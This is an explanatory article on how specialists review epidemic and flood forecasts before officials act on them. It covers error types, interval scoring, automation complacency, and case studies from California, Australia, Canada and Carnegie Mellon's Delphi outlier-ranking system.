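# Human review of machine forecasts in emergency operations centres

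## What reviewers check, and when checking helps

In human review of machine forecasts, specialists check a computer model's forecast before an official acts on it. The specialist is usually an epidemiologist or a modeller in a health department, and a hydrologist or a forecaster on shift in a river or weather service. The reviewer may pass the forecast on as it stands, attach a caveat, or override it, which means changing, replacing or withholding it. The models range from equations for how an infection spreads through a population to neural networks trained on past outbreaks, and agencies often use an ensemble, which combines several models into a single forecast.

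### The operations centre and the people in it

The results of much of this review go to an emergency operations centre, the place and team from which an agency coordinates its response to an emergency. WHO's *Framework for a Public Health Emergency Operations Centre* (2015) describes a physical location, temporary or permanent, for coordinating information and resources. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) also counts virtual and hybrid centres. According to FEMA's *NIMS Emergency Operations Center How-to Quick Reference Guide* (2022), no two centres have exactly the same design, and while some direct tactics in the field, others only find and send resources. All of them collect data from many sources, which analysts summarise in reports for the people who decide.

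Several people may handle a forecast. The modeller runs the model and knows what it assumes. The epidemiologist knows the disease and the quirks of the surveillance data. A duty officer, the official on watch, judges whether a new forecast is reason enough to alert others. A planning chief, who heads the staff that gather information and draft plans, decides what goes into the briefing. Above them there may be what FEMA calls a policy group, in which agency heads or their delegates set priorities and allocate scarce resources. Titles vary, and in a small department one person may fill most of these roles.

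Morgan (2019), writing from the World Health Organization in *How decision makers can use quantitative approaches to guide outbreak responses*, reported that modellers and decision-makers often had little or no contact, so decision-makers did not know about the forecasts or did not understand them. He wanted an analytics team separate from the epidemiologists, who are busy finding cases and rarely have time for analysis. One member of the team would work beside the decision-makers and another in the field. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* recounts that American health departments entered the COVID-19 pandemic with little modelling expertise of their own. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) afterwards set up a forecasting centre and a national network of modelling groups. In a survey reported in *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling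 projects with the hubverse*, 45 of 50 US states and territories expected predictive modelling to be useful for decisions in the next public health emergency.

### Forecasts, scenario projections and nowcasts

The kind of prediction a model produces determines what a reviewer can check. A forecast predicts what will happen given what is known now, usually with probabilities, for example "next week the county's hospitals will admit about 140 patients, with an 80% chance of between 100 and 180". A scenario projection predicts what would happen if certain assumptions held, for example "if the schools close on Monday, admissions will peak at 200". *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* calls forecasts unconditional predictions and scenario projections conditional ones, and adds that modellers do not usually attach a probability to the conditions.

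A nowcast estimates the present. Recent surveillance counts are nearly always too low when first published, because late reports (backfill) keep arriving for days or weeks. The model in *Regional now- and forecasting for data reported with delay* nowcasts by filling in the missing cells of a table of infections by date and reporting delay. Someone who skips this step can mistake missing reports for a decline.

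A reviewer can compare a forecast with what later happened. For a scenario projection, this works only if the assumed conditions came true, which they seldom do exactly, so the reviewer has to concentrate on whether the assumptions were reasonable and whether the results follow from them.

Modellers do not use forecasting terms consistently. At a workshop written up in *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, Marc Baguelin of Imperial College London described the modelling group that reports to the British government's scientific advisers. He used "projection" for an extrapolation that holds present conditions constant and "scenario" for one that changes them. Rodríguez, Kamarthi and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning for data-centric epidemic forecasting*, use "forecast" to cover both projections and predictions, and report that people often conflated the two during the COVID-19 pandemic.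 Early in the pandemic, the media prominently featured projections and long-range predictions, many of which turned out badly wrong, and public trust suffered.

### Five kinds of error

The errors that a reviewer may meet fall into five kinds. The examples are invented.

1. Bad input data: a hospital group uploads three days of admissions on one Monday, and the model extrapolates the jump as a surge.
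2. Software or unit mistakes: a script sends river levels in feet to a model built for metres.
3. Assumptions overtaken by events: a model applies an earlier strain's 2% risk of hospital admission to a new strain that puts 0.5% of patients in hospital.
4. Intervals that are too narrow: an agency publishes 95% ranges all winter, and four outcomes in ten fall outside them.
5. Faulty presentation: a slide for the governor shows a worst-case scenario projection under the title "Forecast".

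These errors call for different skills. A double upload or a unit mistake tends to be visible, for example as a sudden step in a curve or a river higher than its bridges, and a reviewer can settle the matter by checking the raw records or phoning the hospital. When a severity estimate is outdated, the output looks as smooth and plausible as it did last season, because the software still works but conditions no longer match the data the modellers used to fit it (statisticians call this dataset shift). To catch the error, the reviewer needs knowledge from outside the model, from clinicians, laboratories or another country, and needs it early, when the least is known. Reviewers can add the most with this kind of error, but they also have the most scope for mistakes.

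Reviewers can tell that a model's prediction intervals are too narrow only by comparing many of its forecasts with what happened. Presentation errors occur after the model has run, so testing the model won't reveal them, and the reviewer who drafts the slides may have caused them.

The forecasting literature is a poor guide to how often reviewers catch such things. Rodríguez and colleagues observe that real-world forecasting systems need a good deal of human work on anomalous data and on predictions that look wrong to an expert, and that teams do not always account for this work formally. A published accuracy figure may therefore reflect unrecorded manual corrections as well as the model's skill. The gap is not new. *Influenza Forecasting in Human Populations* (Chretien, George and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 35 influenza forecasting studies published since 2000. Two assessed calibration,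 the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, and one brought in expert input systematically.

### Intervals and their scores

Judging whether a reviewer improved a forecast requires a measure of its quality. Most of these epidemic forecasts are given as prediction intervals, which are ranges that should contain the later observation with a stated probability. An 80% interval, for example, should contain it eight times out of ten. Coverage is the share of observations that actually fall within their intervals. *EpiFlow* (2026), a study of forecasting from wastewater, computes coverage for a given date as the proportion of places whose interval included the true value. If 80% intervals cover only half the outcomes, they are too narrow.

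Coverage alone is easy to game, since a forecaster who always answers "between zero and a million" covers everything. The interval score therefore charges for width as well. Take a central interval with lower end l and upper end u, meant to contain the observation with probability 1 − α (for an 80% interval, α is 0.2). Then:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × the distance by which the observation falls outside the interval

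Lower scores are better. Suppose the 80% interval for admissions runs from 100 to 180. If 150 patients arrive, the score is the interval's width, 80. If 200 arrive, 20 above the upper end, the score is 80 + 10 × 20 = 280. The multiplier, 10 in this example, rises with the interval's confidence level and is 40 for a 95% interval.

Forecasters usually give a median and several intervals, and the weighted interval score evaluates them together. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) sets out the version now in general use. Each interval's score is multiplied by α/2, and the results are added to half the distance between the median and the observation. This sum is then divided by the number of intervals plus one half. The weight α/2 cancels the interval score's multiplier of 2/α, so each patient by which the observed count falls outside an interval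 adds one point to the sum, whatever the interval's level.

Suppose the admissions forecast has a median of 140, a 50% interval from 120 to 160 and the same 80% interval as before, and 200 patients arrive. The median contributes 0.5 × 60 = 30. The 50% interval scores 40 + 4 × 40 = 200, or 50 after multiplying by its weight of 0.25. The 80% interval scores 280, or 28 after multiplying by its weight of 0.1. The sum is 108, and dividing by 2.5 gives 43.2. This score is in patients, like an ordinary error. The width of the intervals accounts for 7.2 of it, and predicting too low accounts for the other 36. This split may be more useful to a reviewer than the total, because a forecast that is habitually too low needs a different remedy from one whose intervals are simply too wide.

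The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which gathered forecasts from many American teams, asked for a median and eleven intervals, from 10% to 98%. In 2026 *EpiFlow* described the score as the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* scored human forecasters with the same formula, which puts an expert's revision and a model's output on one scale.

Choosing a score still involves judging what matters. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of hospital beds, one centred on 60 and the other, somewhat sharper, on 80, when the real need turns out to be 190. The lower forecast does better on the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the exact outcome, because its tail is a little fatter. The higher forecast does better on the weighted interval score, where lower is better, with 88.9 against 105.3 in figures later supplied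 by Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2022) in *Correction*. A planner would probably agree with the weighted interval score, since the higher forecast would have led to more beds. But both forecasts were bad, as they gave demand only a one-in-twenty chance of exceeding 118 and 128 beds respectively.

Reviewers cannot calculate any of these scores when they review a forecast, because the outcome has not yet been observed. They do have the record of earlier forecasts, and agencies act on it. Rodríguez and colleagues note that CDC at times removed COVID-19 case forecasts for two to four weeks ahead from its website because of doubts about their calibration.

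### Complacency, bias and under-reliance

Reviewers can fail in at least three ways. Automation complacency is monitoring an automatic system less because one expects it to be right. For example, a duty officer busy with telephone calls may not check the gauge readings because the river model has been right all month, and so miss an error in that night's forecast. Automation bias is following a machine's advice, or failing to act because the machine gave none, when other available information shows this to be wrong. An officer who sees that the water is well above the predicted level but issues the forecast anyway is showing this bias. Under-reliance is ignoring machine advice that is right, as when an officer lowers a correct prediction of a record crest because the figure seems absurd.

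Complacency is thus a fault in how reviewers look at information, and bias is a fault in how they decide, though the two are harder to separate in practice. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the empirical studies up to that time, treats them as overlapping phenomena with attention at the centre of both, and finds them in experts as well as novices. Either can appear in an agency's log as a bad forecast that went out unchanged, so an investigator must know what the reviewer looked at to tell them apart.

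*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines complacency strictly: a person monitoring an automated system checks it less often than some reasonable standard requires, and performance fails as a result. Low vigilance alone does not meet this definition. The definition is difficult to apply because someone has to decide how often a duty officer should check a model that is nearly always right.

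A long record of accurate forecasts also makes a model's outdated assumptions more dangerous. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a medical example in which a usually reliable system keeps making confident but wrong predictions about a kind of case absent from its training data, and a busy clinician does not question them. Reviewers could similarly miss the errors of a model fitted to past influenza seasons when a new strain arrives.

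Research on AI advice usually considers both under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice, and over-reliance, the acceptance of wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses "appropriate reliance" only for people who can tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. Under-reliance can be the larger problem. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, teams failed to take up correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. However, when the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, the rate at which teams were misled rose above 10%. Quiz questions are very different from flood warnings, but an emergency team that consults several models faces a similar risk, because models that share an outdated assumption can agree on a wrong forecast.

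A list of overrides is not enough to measure either fault. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) compares a person's initial decision with the final one, but this gives no measure when the person and the machine agreed from the start. Forecast reviewers often see the model's output before forming their own view. Unless the agency has them write down an estimate first, nobody can later tell whether they relied on the model or reached the same view independently.

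### An illustrative calculation

Whether review helps on balance depends on how often the model is wrong. In an invented example, 10 of 100 forecasts are bad enough to mislead a decision-maker. The reviewer fixes 60% of the bad forecasts but spoils 5% of the good ones. On average, the reviewer therefore fixes 6 forecasts and spoils 4.5, which is a modest gain if both kinds of error are equally harmful.

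If the model improves until only 2 forecasts in 100 are bad, the same reviewer's repairs fall to 1.2 per 100 forecasts, and the number of good forecasts spoiled rises to 4.9. Review is then worthwhile only if letting a bad forecast through does more than about four times as much harm as spoiling a good one (4.9 divided by 1.2 is 4.1). If the two errors are equally harmful, review helps only when more than roughly 8 forecasts in 100 are bad.

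| Invented case, per 100 forecasts | Repaired | Harmed | A missed error must cost at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bad, reviewer checks all | 6 | 4.5 | 0.75 times a wrong override |
| 2 bad, reviewer checks all | 1.2 | 4.9 | 4.1 times |
| 2 bad, complacency halves the catch rate to 30% | 0.6 | 4.9 | 8.2 times |
| 2 bad, reviewer checks only 10 flagged forecasts, both bad ones among them | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.33 times |

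The second-to-last row weakens the case for checking every forecast, because a better model leaves fewer errors to catch and may well make the reviewer less watchful. In the last row, by contrast, the reviewer checks only flagged forecasts and does far less damage. This moves the reviewer from being "in the loop", working on every forecast, to being "over the loop", supervising an automatic system and stepping in when needed. However, the last row assumes that the flag is perfect. A screen for odd-looking numbers would catch the river level in feet but could easily miss the outdated severity.

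A cost ratio of four is plausible in an emergency. Morgan points out that people may die if planners underestimate what an outbreak response needs, while an overestimate ties up supplies that another outbreak may lack. But a wrong override can cause an underestimate, as a bad model can, so the ratio depends on whether the change raises or lowers the forecast as well as on who made it.

The calculation doesn't account for delay. An hour of checking does no harm in a weekly influenza forecast but may use up most of the warning time before a flash flood. The calculation also treats every error as the same size, although a reviewer who makes many forecasts slightly worse but prevents one tenfold error is probably still worth having. It omits caveats, which can warn a decision-maker without changing a number, and accountability. An official may be willing to order an evacuation based on a forecast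 signed by a named hydrologist, but not based on the same figures straight from a computer. In that case, the signature is useful even when the reviewer changes nothing.

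## From model run to briefing: California and other agencies

The California Department of Public Health founded a modelling team in the summer of 2020 and that same summer launched the California COVID Assessment Tool (CalCAT), a public website of model results. The team has since extended its work to influenza, West Nile virus and congenital syphilis. Its chief described this history to other health departments in June 2026, in a session of the *CORI Community of Practice Summer Series (Part 2)* (2026), run by the Center for Outbreak Response Innovation at Johns Hopkins University.

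### California: from surveillance data to a stay-at-home order

CalCAT's results start as surveillance data from several sources, which modellers must reconcile and adjust before any model can use them. Several models then run on the data. The team began adding its own COVID-19 models in 2021 and influenza forecasts in 2022. It regards combining forecasts as one of the main services modelling can offer. The website covers the state, its regions and its counties, and shows nowcasts of the effective reproduction number (how many people each infected person is infecting on average), forecasts and scenario projections. Visitors can download the figures with technical notes on how to read them. More than 100,000 people have used the site.

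Publishing the forecasts lets more people review them. The team developed the site with local health departments, so a county epidemiologist can look at the state's curve for that county and object that, say, the main hospital has just closed a ward. Outsiders can also check the forecasts against later counts, if someone saves each version before the next one replaces it. However, the team did not publish its modelling for the 2022 mpox outbreak.

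The presentation describes no formal sign-off between the model run and the briefing, but it does show how the team qualified its results. When the Omicron variant of the coronavirus appeared in late 2021, nobody yet knew how severe it was, so the modellers ran scenarios with the hospital admission rate raised and lowered by half, and with two levels of transmissibility. They attached a note that the results were preliminary and rested on many assumptions. If the central severity implied 1,000 admissions (an invented figure), the low and high assumptions would give 500 and 1,500. A hospital planner would have found it uncomfortable to prepare for a threefold range, but the range probably reflected what anyone knew at the time.

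A year earlier, in the winter of 2020, California imposed a regional stay-at-home order, the decision most closely linked to the team's field. According to the Center for Outbreak Response Innovation session, modelling of intensive-care capacity drove the order. Such modelling starts from the fact that, when admissions are steady, the number of occupied beds equals daily admissions multiplied by the average stay. In an invented region with 600 staffed intensive-care beds, 30 patients arriving each day and staying 16 days would fill 480 beds and leave 20% free. If they stayed 18 days, they would fill 540 beds and leave 10% free. If they stayed 16 days but nurses fell ill and the region could staff only 560 beds, about 14% would be free.

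Small errors in these inputs could therefore move a region across the threshold an order uses. A reviewer can reduce these errors by asking hospitals how many beds they can staff and how long their patients have been staying. A reviewer can also question a model that disagrees with the rest, or attach a wider range to the forecast. Checking cannot establish how many people will cancel their holiday gatherings, or whether they will obey the order. The threshold is a policy choice, which a modeller can inform but has no authority to make.

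An order also makes the projection behind it hard to test. If the wards do not fill, the order may have worked or the projection may have been too high, and bed counts alone cannot show which. The California team's chief observed that models usually give officials situational awareness and are one piece of evidence among several. There are anecdotes of models changing a decision, but it is hard to prove that officials would have decided otherwise without the model, and this is also true of the stay-at-home order.

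A model's good record last winter gives reviewers little reason to relax this winter. The team found that the same model, with the same target and the same kinds of input, can perform very differently from one respiratory season to the next. Relative to a simple baseline, the ensemble's influenza forecasts have been improving, while its COVID-19 forecasts have become worse since the 2024–25 season. According to the presentation, when a model's estimate departs markedly from the baseline, something may have changed, and the team should turn to scenarios. A reviewer can apply this test before any outcome is known.

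### Australian influenza forecasts, 2015 to 2017

Judging what reviewers contribute requires the forecasts from before and after their changes. Modellers at the University of Melbourne published both for an influenza season that their model forecast badly.

The collaboration began in Melbourne in 2015. *Epidemic forecasts as a tool for public health* (2017), the group's account of that pilot, reports that the modellers presented weekly forecasts at meetings of the health department's surveillance unit. Staff evaluated the forecasts, and the modellers updated them using expert opinion. Laboratories and clinics were reporting far more cases than the intensity of the season warranted, and the reports arrived late. After the modellers adjusted for the delays and the greater readiness to report, both their picture of the current situation and their forecasts improved.

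In 2016 and 2017 the group extended the forecasts to Sydney, Brisbane, Gold Coast and Toowoomba. *Anatomy of a seasonal influenza epidemic forecast* (Moss, Zarebski and colleagues, 2019) describes the routine. Every Thursday from April to November, the group ran the model on case counts up to the previous Sunday. The lead modeller then emailed a summary and analysis to public health staff in the three states, who commented on whether the predictions were plausible and useful. The staff had the median forecast, 50% and 90% intervals, and their own knowledge of local testing and reporting. They could reply before the next weekly run, which gave them more time than reviewers usually have in an emergency.

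By then the group had automated one lesson from the 2015 meetings. If last week's count had risen by 50 since it was first published, the model allowed for the same rise in this week's count, from 300 to 350. When the modellers ran the forecast for the last week of July 2016, Sydney had reported 838 cases for that week. The method gave an upper estimate of 1,238, and the final count was 1,191. The average error of these estimates was about 5% to 13% of the final count outside Melbourne and more than 30% in Melbourne, where reports took longer to arrive.

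The 2017 season exposed a different fault. The modellers had just narrowed the model's starting assumptions to epidemics of roughly the same timing and size as past ones. This made early forecasts more precise and, at first, more accurate. Then case counts in July and August rose above both the historical record and the experts' expectations, and the epidemics fell outside the range the model allowed.

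The modellers corrected the observation probability, which is the chance that an infected person sees a doctor, has a sample taken and is included in the official count. They multiplied it by four, based on the weekly discussions with health staff and the experience of 2015. Moss and colleagues call this a coarse adjustment and concede that they had no strong evidence against a factor of three or five.

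Changing this probability stretches the curve and also changes when it peaks. Suppose that a city of two million has reported 5,000 cases (the figures are invented). If one infection in 100 enters the count, 500,000 people have already caught influenza, a quarter of the city, and the virus will soon run short of people to infect. If four in 100 do, only 125,000 have caught it, about 6%, so the same 5,000 reports imply a later peak and many more reported cases to come.

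The modellers made the change two weeks before the peak in Sydney and Gold Coast, three weeks before in Brisbane and Toowoomba, and five weeks before in Melbourne. Their predictions of when the peak would come improved greatly, but every forecast still underestimated how high it would be. The group would have liked to act sooner, since a correction two weeks before the peak leaves hospitals little time to use it.

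This is better evidence than most accounts of expert review provide. The reviewers made their judgement before they knew the outcome, and readers can compare the two sets of forecasts. But the five cities shared one season and one multiplier, so they are not five independent tests. The people who made the adjustment also evaluated it. The comparison also can't separate the health staff's contribution from that of the modellers, who had seen testing behaviour distort their forecasts two years before.

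Moss, Zarebski and colleagues (2019) report in a companion paper, *Accounting for Healthcare-Seeking Behaviours and Testing Practices in Real-Time Influenza Forecasts*, that until the end of July the model predicted peaks of ordinary size in early August, and that expert opinion agreed. The experts had been receiving the model's output every week, so their agreement may not have been independent. The reviewers missed the error for several weeks and acted when they could no longer reconcile the counts with the forecast.

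The companion paper then examines whether better information would have warned them. It uses Flutracking, an online survey in which participants report each week whether they had influenza-like symptoms, sought care or were tested. In most states, the share of ill participants who were tested rose markedly in 2017, before the epidemic peaked. The modellers multiplied this change by a factor chosen using the 2014 to 2016 seasons, then used the result to adjust the observation probability. The best value for the factor was 1.75, which implies that testing behaviour shifted 75% more in the general population than among the survey's participants.

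Applied retrospectively to 2017, the method improved the forecasts for Sydney, Brisbane and Melbourne. It would have pointed to later and larger peaks while the model and the experts still expected an ordinary season. But it made the forecasts for Perth worse. Perth's counts came from a public laboratory, and 40% to 60% of them were hospital patients. Doctors would probably have tested people that ill in any year, so the counts needed little correction for changes in testing habits. The survey data would therefore have given reviewers better information but not replaced them, because someone still had to know where each city's counts came from.

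### New Zealand and Canada

New Zealand reviewed its COVID-19 modelling before the advice reached government. Rao, Tanveer and colleagues (2025), in *The utility of infectious disease modelling in informing decisions for outbreak response*, describe a rapid form of peer review in which specialists from several disciplines examined the modelling. The modelling went through two rounds, which let the teams clarify points with one another. Policymakers asked for particular simulations in "scenario sandpit" discussions.

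A second round helps catch correct answers to questions the minister did not ask, a fault that no accuracy score detects. Specialists from outside modelling can also challenge assumptions about behaviour or hospital practice that a modeller may take for granted. The sandpit gave policymakers a proper way to influence the work, by changing the assumptions in a scenario instead of arguing with its result. Officials could abuse it by asking only for scenarios that suited a decision they had already made. New Zealand's arrangement is worth knowing about, but Rao and colleagues give no figures for how long the reviews took or how often they altered a result, so its success has yet to be measured.

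The Public Health Agency of Canada's COVID-19 forecasts showed where the epidemic was heading, alongside short-term scenarios of what might happen if the authorities tightened or relaxed restrictions. Ogden, Acheson and colleagues (2024), who were members of the agency's external modelling network, drew lessons from this work in *Mathematical modelling for pandemic preparedness in Canada*. Combining forecasts and scenarios is appealing for a briefing because officials want to know both what is coming and what they can do about it, but it also puts two curves with different meanings on one page.

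Early in the pandemic, some Canadian politicians, journalists and members of the public mistook a worst-case scenario for a forecast. After the country imposed public health measures, the worst case did not occur, and critics concluded that the modellers had been wrong and the danger had been exaggerated.

Ogden and colleagues want epidemiologists, clinicians, microbiologists and immunologists to advise the modellers, so that models represent infection and recovery realistically, and communication specialists to explain the results. They warn that additional detail can make a model more realistic, but also makes undetected errors and badly chosen parameters more likely and the standard checks harder to run. They consider general criteria for telling a good model from a bad one unfinished.

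They suggest withholding results from a model that is still in early development, or that did poorly when compared with data, because presenting them may make an agency's decision-makers lose confidence in modelling altogether. A very uncertain model can still be worth presenting if the question is broad enough. It may be unable to predict how far infections will fall if contacts drop by a tenth, but still show reliably that an outbreak will be large and that acting is better than doing nothing. The reviewer therefore has to judge the forecast against the decision it will inform, which requires some knowledge of both.

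### What the outbreak-modelling literature measured

Rao and colleagues had hoped to find out how useful models had been in actual outbreaks. They searched for peer-reviewed work published between January 2019 and May 2024, screened 3,965 articles, added some that experts suggested, and ended up with 33 articles. Of these, 27 dealt with COVID-19 and 25 came from high-income countries.

None of the 33 published accounts assessed usefulness objectively. In 31, modellers reflected on their own efforts, and only two presented the views of decision-makers. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that modellers may also prefer not to write about advice that failed or that officials ignored. The published accounts therefore probably lean towards successes.

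The articles do describe many checks on the models themselves. Modellers compared forecasts with later data, fitted models to observations, and ran sensitivity analyses, which show how much a result changes when an assumption changes. Some compared different kinds of model or combined them in an ensemble. Others tracked a model's performance during the outbreak or sent results to independent groups. Results often passed from technical groups to advisory bodies and then to ministers through a chief scientific adviser, as in England, where modelling groups first had to reach a consensus.

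These checks test different things, though all are called "validation". Fitting a model to past data shows that it can reproduce the past, which the Australian model of early 2017 could also do. A sensitivity analysis shows which assumptions affect the results, but not whether those assumptions are true. Only comparing a forecast with later observations tests its accuracy.

In one of the two studies that recorded how decision-makers reacted to agreement or disagreement between models, those in North Carolina gained confidence when several models agreed and felt uncertain when they diverged. That confidence is sound only if the models do not share a faulty assumption. Six of the articles reported uncertain or conflicting projections, and in the Eastern Mediterranean region conflicting results left decision-makers confused, mistrustful and less interested in models.

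Rao and colleagues did not tally whether human review improved forecasts, and they report no study that measured it. The closest they come is a claim from the American influenza forecasting network that partnerships between government and academic experts led to more accurate predictions, which concerns collaboration in general. The gap in the literature is probably a little smaller than their review suggests, since it does not cite the Australian influenza papers, which compare forecasts before and after an expert correction. The review also excluded work without peer review and did not actively look for machine-learning models. Agencies would record overrides in situation reports, which seldom appear in journals.

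### Emergency staff, training and AI tools

Coordinators often struggle to use a forecast because nobody nearby can explain it. In April 2016, researchers at the University of New South Wales invited Australian officials, doctors, academics and defence staff to a workshop on modelling in epidemics. *Translation of Real-Time Infectious Disease Modeling into Routine Public Health Practice* (Muscatello, Chughtai and colleagues, 2017) analysed the discussion among the 29 participants. They thought well of modelling but rarely used it, and most felt that their organisations lacked the expertise. One was "nervous about using the outputs of the tool" without someone at hand who understood it.

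The workshop was small and is now a decade old. Five of those present belonged to the research team, and only one participant came from a state government, the level at which the influenza forecasts were then running. Still, it gave a specific account of why people hesitate. Participants wanted to see a model's assumptions, change them as local evidence came in, and be told plainly what the result meant. They wanted weekly, local forecasts because they had to roster staff and order protective equipment. Muscatello and colleagues summarise an earlier American survey, from 2007, which found that emergency managers were more familiar with modelling than health officials were, but doubted that health models could readily inform a practical plan of action.

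Expertise also disappears if an agency has no use for it between emergencies. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, Canadian modellers formed a national network, which advised on the influenza pandemic of 2009 and kept working with health agencies until 2018. When COVID-19 arrived two years later, most of the links with those agencies had gone, and the authorities had to assemble new groups during the crisis. Ogden and colleagues conclude that health agencies need modellers on their own staff. An agency without them can neither review nor adapt a model, so it must take outside work on trust and may misreport the results to decision-makers. The workshop's organisers suggested using models in ordinary influenza seasons and in emergency exercises, as was done with the weekly Australian forecasts, so that staff would know them before a pandemic.

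Time is the other constraint. A talk in the same session as the California presentation covered the "7-1-7" target for outbreaks, which gives health authorities seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify and seven more to start an effective response. The speaker advised having lines of communication in place and not waiting for certainty before escalating. A weekly exchange of emails works for seasonal influenza but would take seven days when the target allows one for notification. An agency that wants both speed and review has to decide beforehand which checks come before the alert and which can follow it.

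Campbell (2026), in *Integrating AI Into Governmental Public Health Decision Making*, proposes that agencies let experts review flagged outputs at important decision points, train staff to interpret them, write rules for overriding them, and monitor accuracy during the emergency. She also calls for independent experts to examine a tool before its first use and for an investigation after any suspected harm. Elected officials would keep the final authority. The proposals are reasonable, but the article is a viewpoint and does not test them. It cites evidence that earlier digital health projects often had weak effects where staff skills, data or organisation fell short.

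Campbell illustrates the proposals with a hypothetical state that forecasts hospital admissions during an influenza season. Epidemiologists review every forecast before it goes out. Midway through the season a more severe strain appears, and the model underestimates demand because it was trained on data from milder years. The reviewers notice the error within 48 hours and correct it. The 48 hours is part of the example and is not a finding.

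The nearest real counterpart is Australia in 2017, where the correction took much longer. Reported cases could have risen because of more infections, more severe illness or more testing, and nobody could tell which from the counts alone. Two days might be enough if hospitals reported severity directly and quickly, and if the new strain differed enough from the old one. If the first sign is an ambiguous rise in reported cases, a reviewer who waits for better evidence is not necessarily complacent.

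Campbell suggests that officials log each disagreement with a model's output and that developers use the log when they retrain the model. The log would at least make such episodes easier to study. An agency that also kept the original forecast, the reviewer's reason and the eventual outcome could work out which kinds of override had helped. It should wait for the outcomes before retraining, or it will build its reviewers' mistakes into the model. Even so, the log would have recorded little in July 2017, because the Australian experts agreed with the model.

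## Screening data and submitted forecasts: two American systems

The Australian modellers and health staff could discuss every city's forecast each week because they covered only five cities. Two American systems have handled far more material than their staff could read. The Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University looks for errors and early signs of outbreaks in the surveillance data used to make forecasts. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub gathered finished forecasts from dozens of teams and combined them for the CDC. In both systems, software does most of the screening, which changes what reviewers do.

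### Ranking millions of data points

Delphi's daily intake grew more than a thousandfold in three years, to between three and four million values in 200,000 to 300,000 series (Joshi, Townes and colleagues, 2024, *Outlier Ranking in Large-Scale Public Health Streams*). One series might be the daily share of doctor visits for COVID-like symptoms in a single county. The usual method for finding suspicious values checks each series separately and raises an alert when a value crosses that series' threshold. At this volume, the method produced 14,000 to 20,000 alerts, all with the same top priority and many false.

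The alerts were hard to interpret as well as numerous. *Reducing Alert Fatigue Through AI Ranking* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), describes the monitoring system that Delphi now uses. It reports that reviewers who saw a run of dull alerts could not tell whether the day was calm or someone had set the thresholds badly. Delphi's reviewers stopped using the alerts and went back to searching charts by hand.

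The new system ranks values instead. The 2026 paper calls the ranking method AI, although the version that Delphi deployed in 2023 contains no neural network. It has four steps:

1. Predict each value from the neighbouring days in the same series, giving about 40% less weight to each further day.
2. Measure the surprise, which is the gap between the predicted and the observed value relative to the usual gaps in that series. Multiply it by the logarithm of the series' length and the logarithm of the region's population.
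3. Build a yardstick. Put regions into groups of siblings, such as the counties of one state, and keep only the largest surprise in each group on each of up to 28 surrounding days. With Delphi's 369 groups, this gives at most 10,332 values.
4. Score the new value by the share of the yardstick that its surprise exceeds, with a small reduction if much of the yardstick is missing.

A value that exceeds all but ten of the 10,332 reference values scores about 0.999. The system scores every value of an indicator against the same reference set, so a reviewer can compare scores from different counties. Because the set consists of the largest surprises of recent weeks, ordinary fluctuations seldom score near the top. In July and August 2023, about 21 values a day tied for first place, compared with about 14,000 under an older ranking method.

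Fewer ties help only if the ranking puts the right values first. *Computationally Assisted Quality Control for Public Health Data Streams* (2023), an earlier Delphi study, warned that non-experts label outliers unreliably and that success on artificial outliers rarely carries over to real epidemiological data. Joshi, Townes and colleagues therefore asked 17 people who regularly work with public health data to rank real examples. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the new method scored 0.95 and the next-best combination 0.78. The test favoured the new method somewhat, since the researchers had picked examples that its scores separated clearly. In a more practical week-long comparison, experts reviewed ten random values from the old method's ties and then the new ranking's top ten, where they found four times as many outliers worth investigating.

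The 2023 version's population weighting meant that a county of 10,000 people needed a surprise 1.75 times as large as a state of ten million did to get the same result in the second step. More importantly for epidemics, the method looks for sudden jumps, and its scores did not match the experts' judgement at turning points or within trends longer than a week. A new strain that raised admissions by a few per cent a day might therefore never reach the top of the list. Delphi's experts accepted this limitation because a more accurate method needed more computation.

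### The three reviewers

Delphi's users include health officials, modellers and journalists. In interviews and design sessions with five health departments, users said they worried that important events would go unnoticed and that an unexplained algorithm would neglect thinly populated places, as older alert systems had done. They also wanted someone to supply context when data were missing or changing quickly, and would not commit resources to a finding unless a person had verified it.

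Three data reviewers do this work. Each sees a list of series with the highest scores at the top. Opening a row brings up a map and a chart, on which the reviewer can overlay figures for the state, neighbouring counties or smaller areas within the region. Suppose positive tests triple in one county overnight. If the surrounding counties are rising too, an outbreak is plausible. If the only other counties with a jump use the same laboratory, and hospital visits are flat, the laboratory has probably uploaded a backlog.

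The reviewer then records the type of event, its severity (low, medium or high), and whether the flagged value was its source. In about 14% of events, the source was instead a value near the flagged one. Reviewers can also combine events into a larger finding. For example, one noted that several counties in Puerto Rico were having repeated spikes of respiratory illness in the same month. Finally, the reviewer decides whether to open another row or stop for the day.

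Joshi, Gormley and colleagues followed the reviewers for three months while adding features to the interface one at a time. On average, the reviewers recorded 54 times as many events per minute as with the earlier dashboard, and five times as many as with a prototype that already ranked the series. They recorded up to 49 events in a session, compared with one or two with the dashboard. They also spent longer on each row as features were added, so they were probably faster because they reached the right rows sooner, not because they skimmed.

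The figure of 54 mostly shows how slow it is to search millions of values by eye. The fivefold gain over the prototype is a better measure of the interface, but the study had no control group, and practice may explain part of the gain. A reviewer can also raise the count by recording trivial events. The researchers report that nobody edited a record during the evaluation, whereas the prototype's records had needed at least three corrections. That is weak evidence of accuracy, because a record may have gone unedited only because nobody looked at it again. A separate check, which matched the combined findings to notable public health events, is more reassuring.

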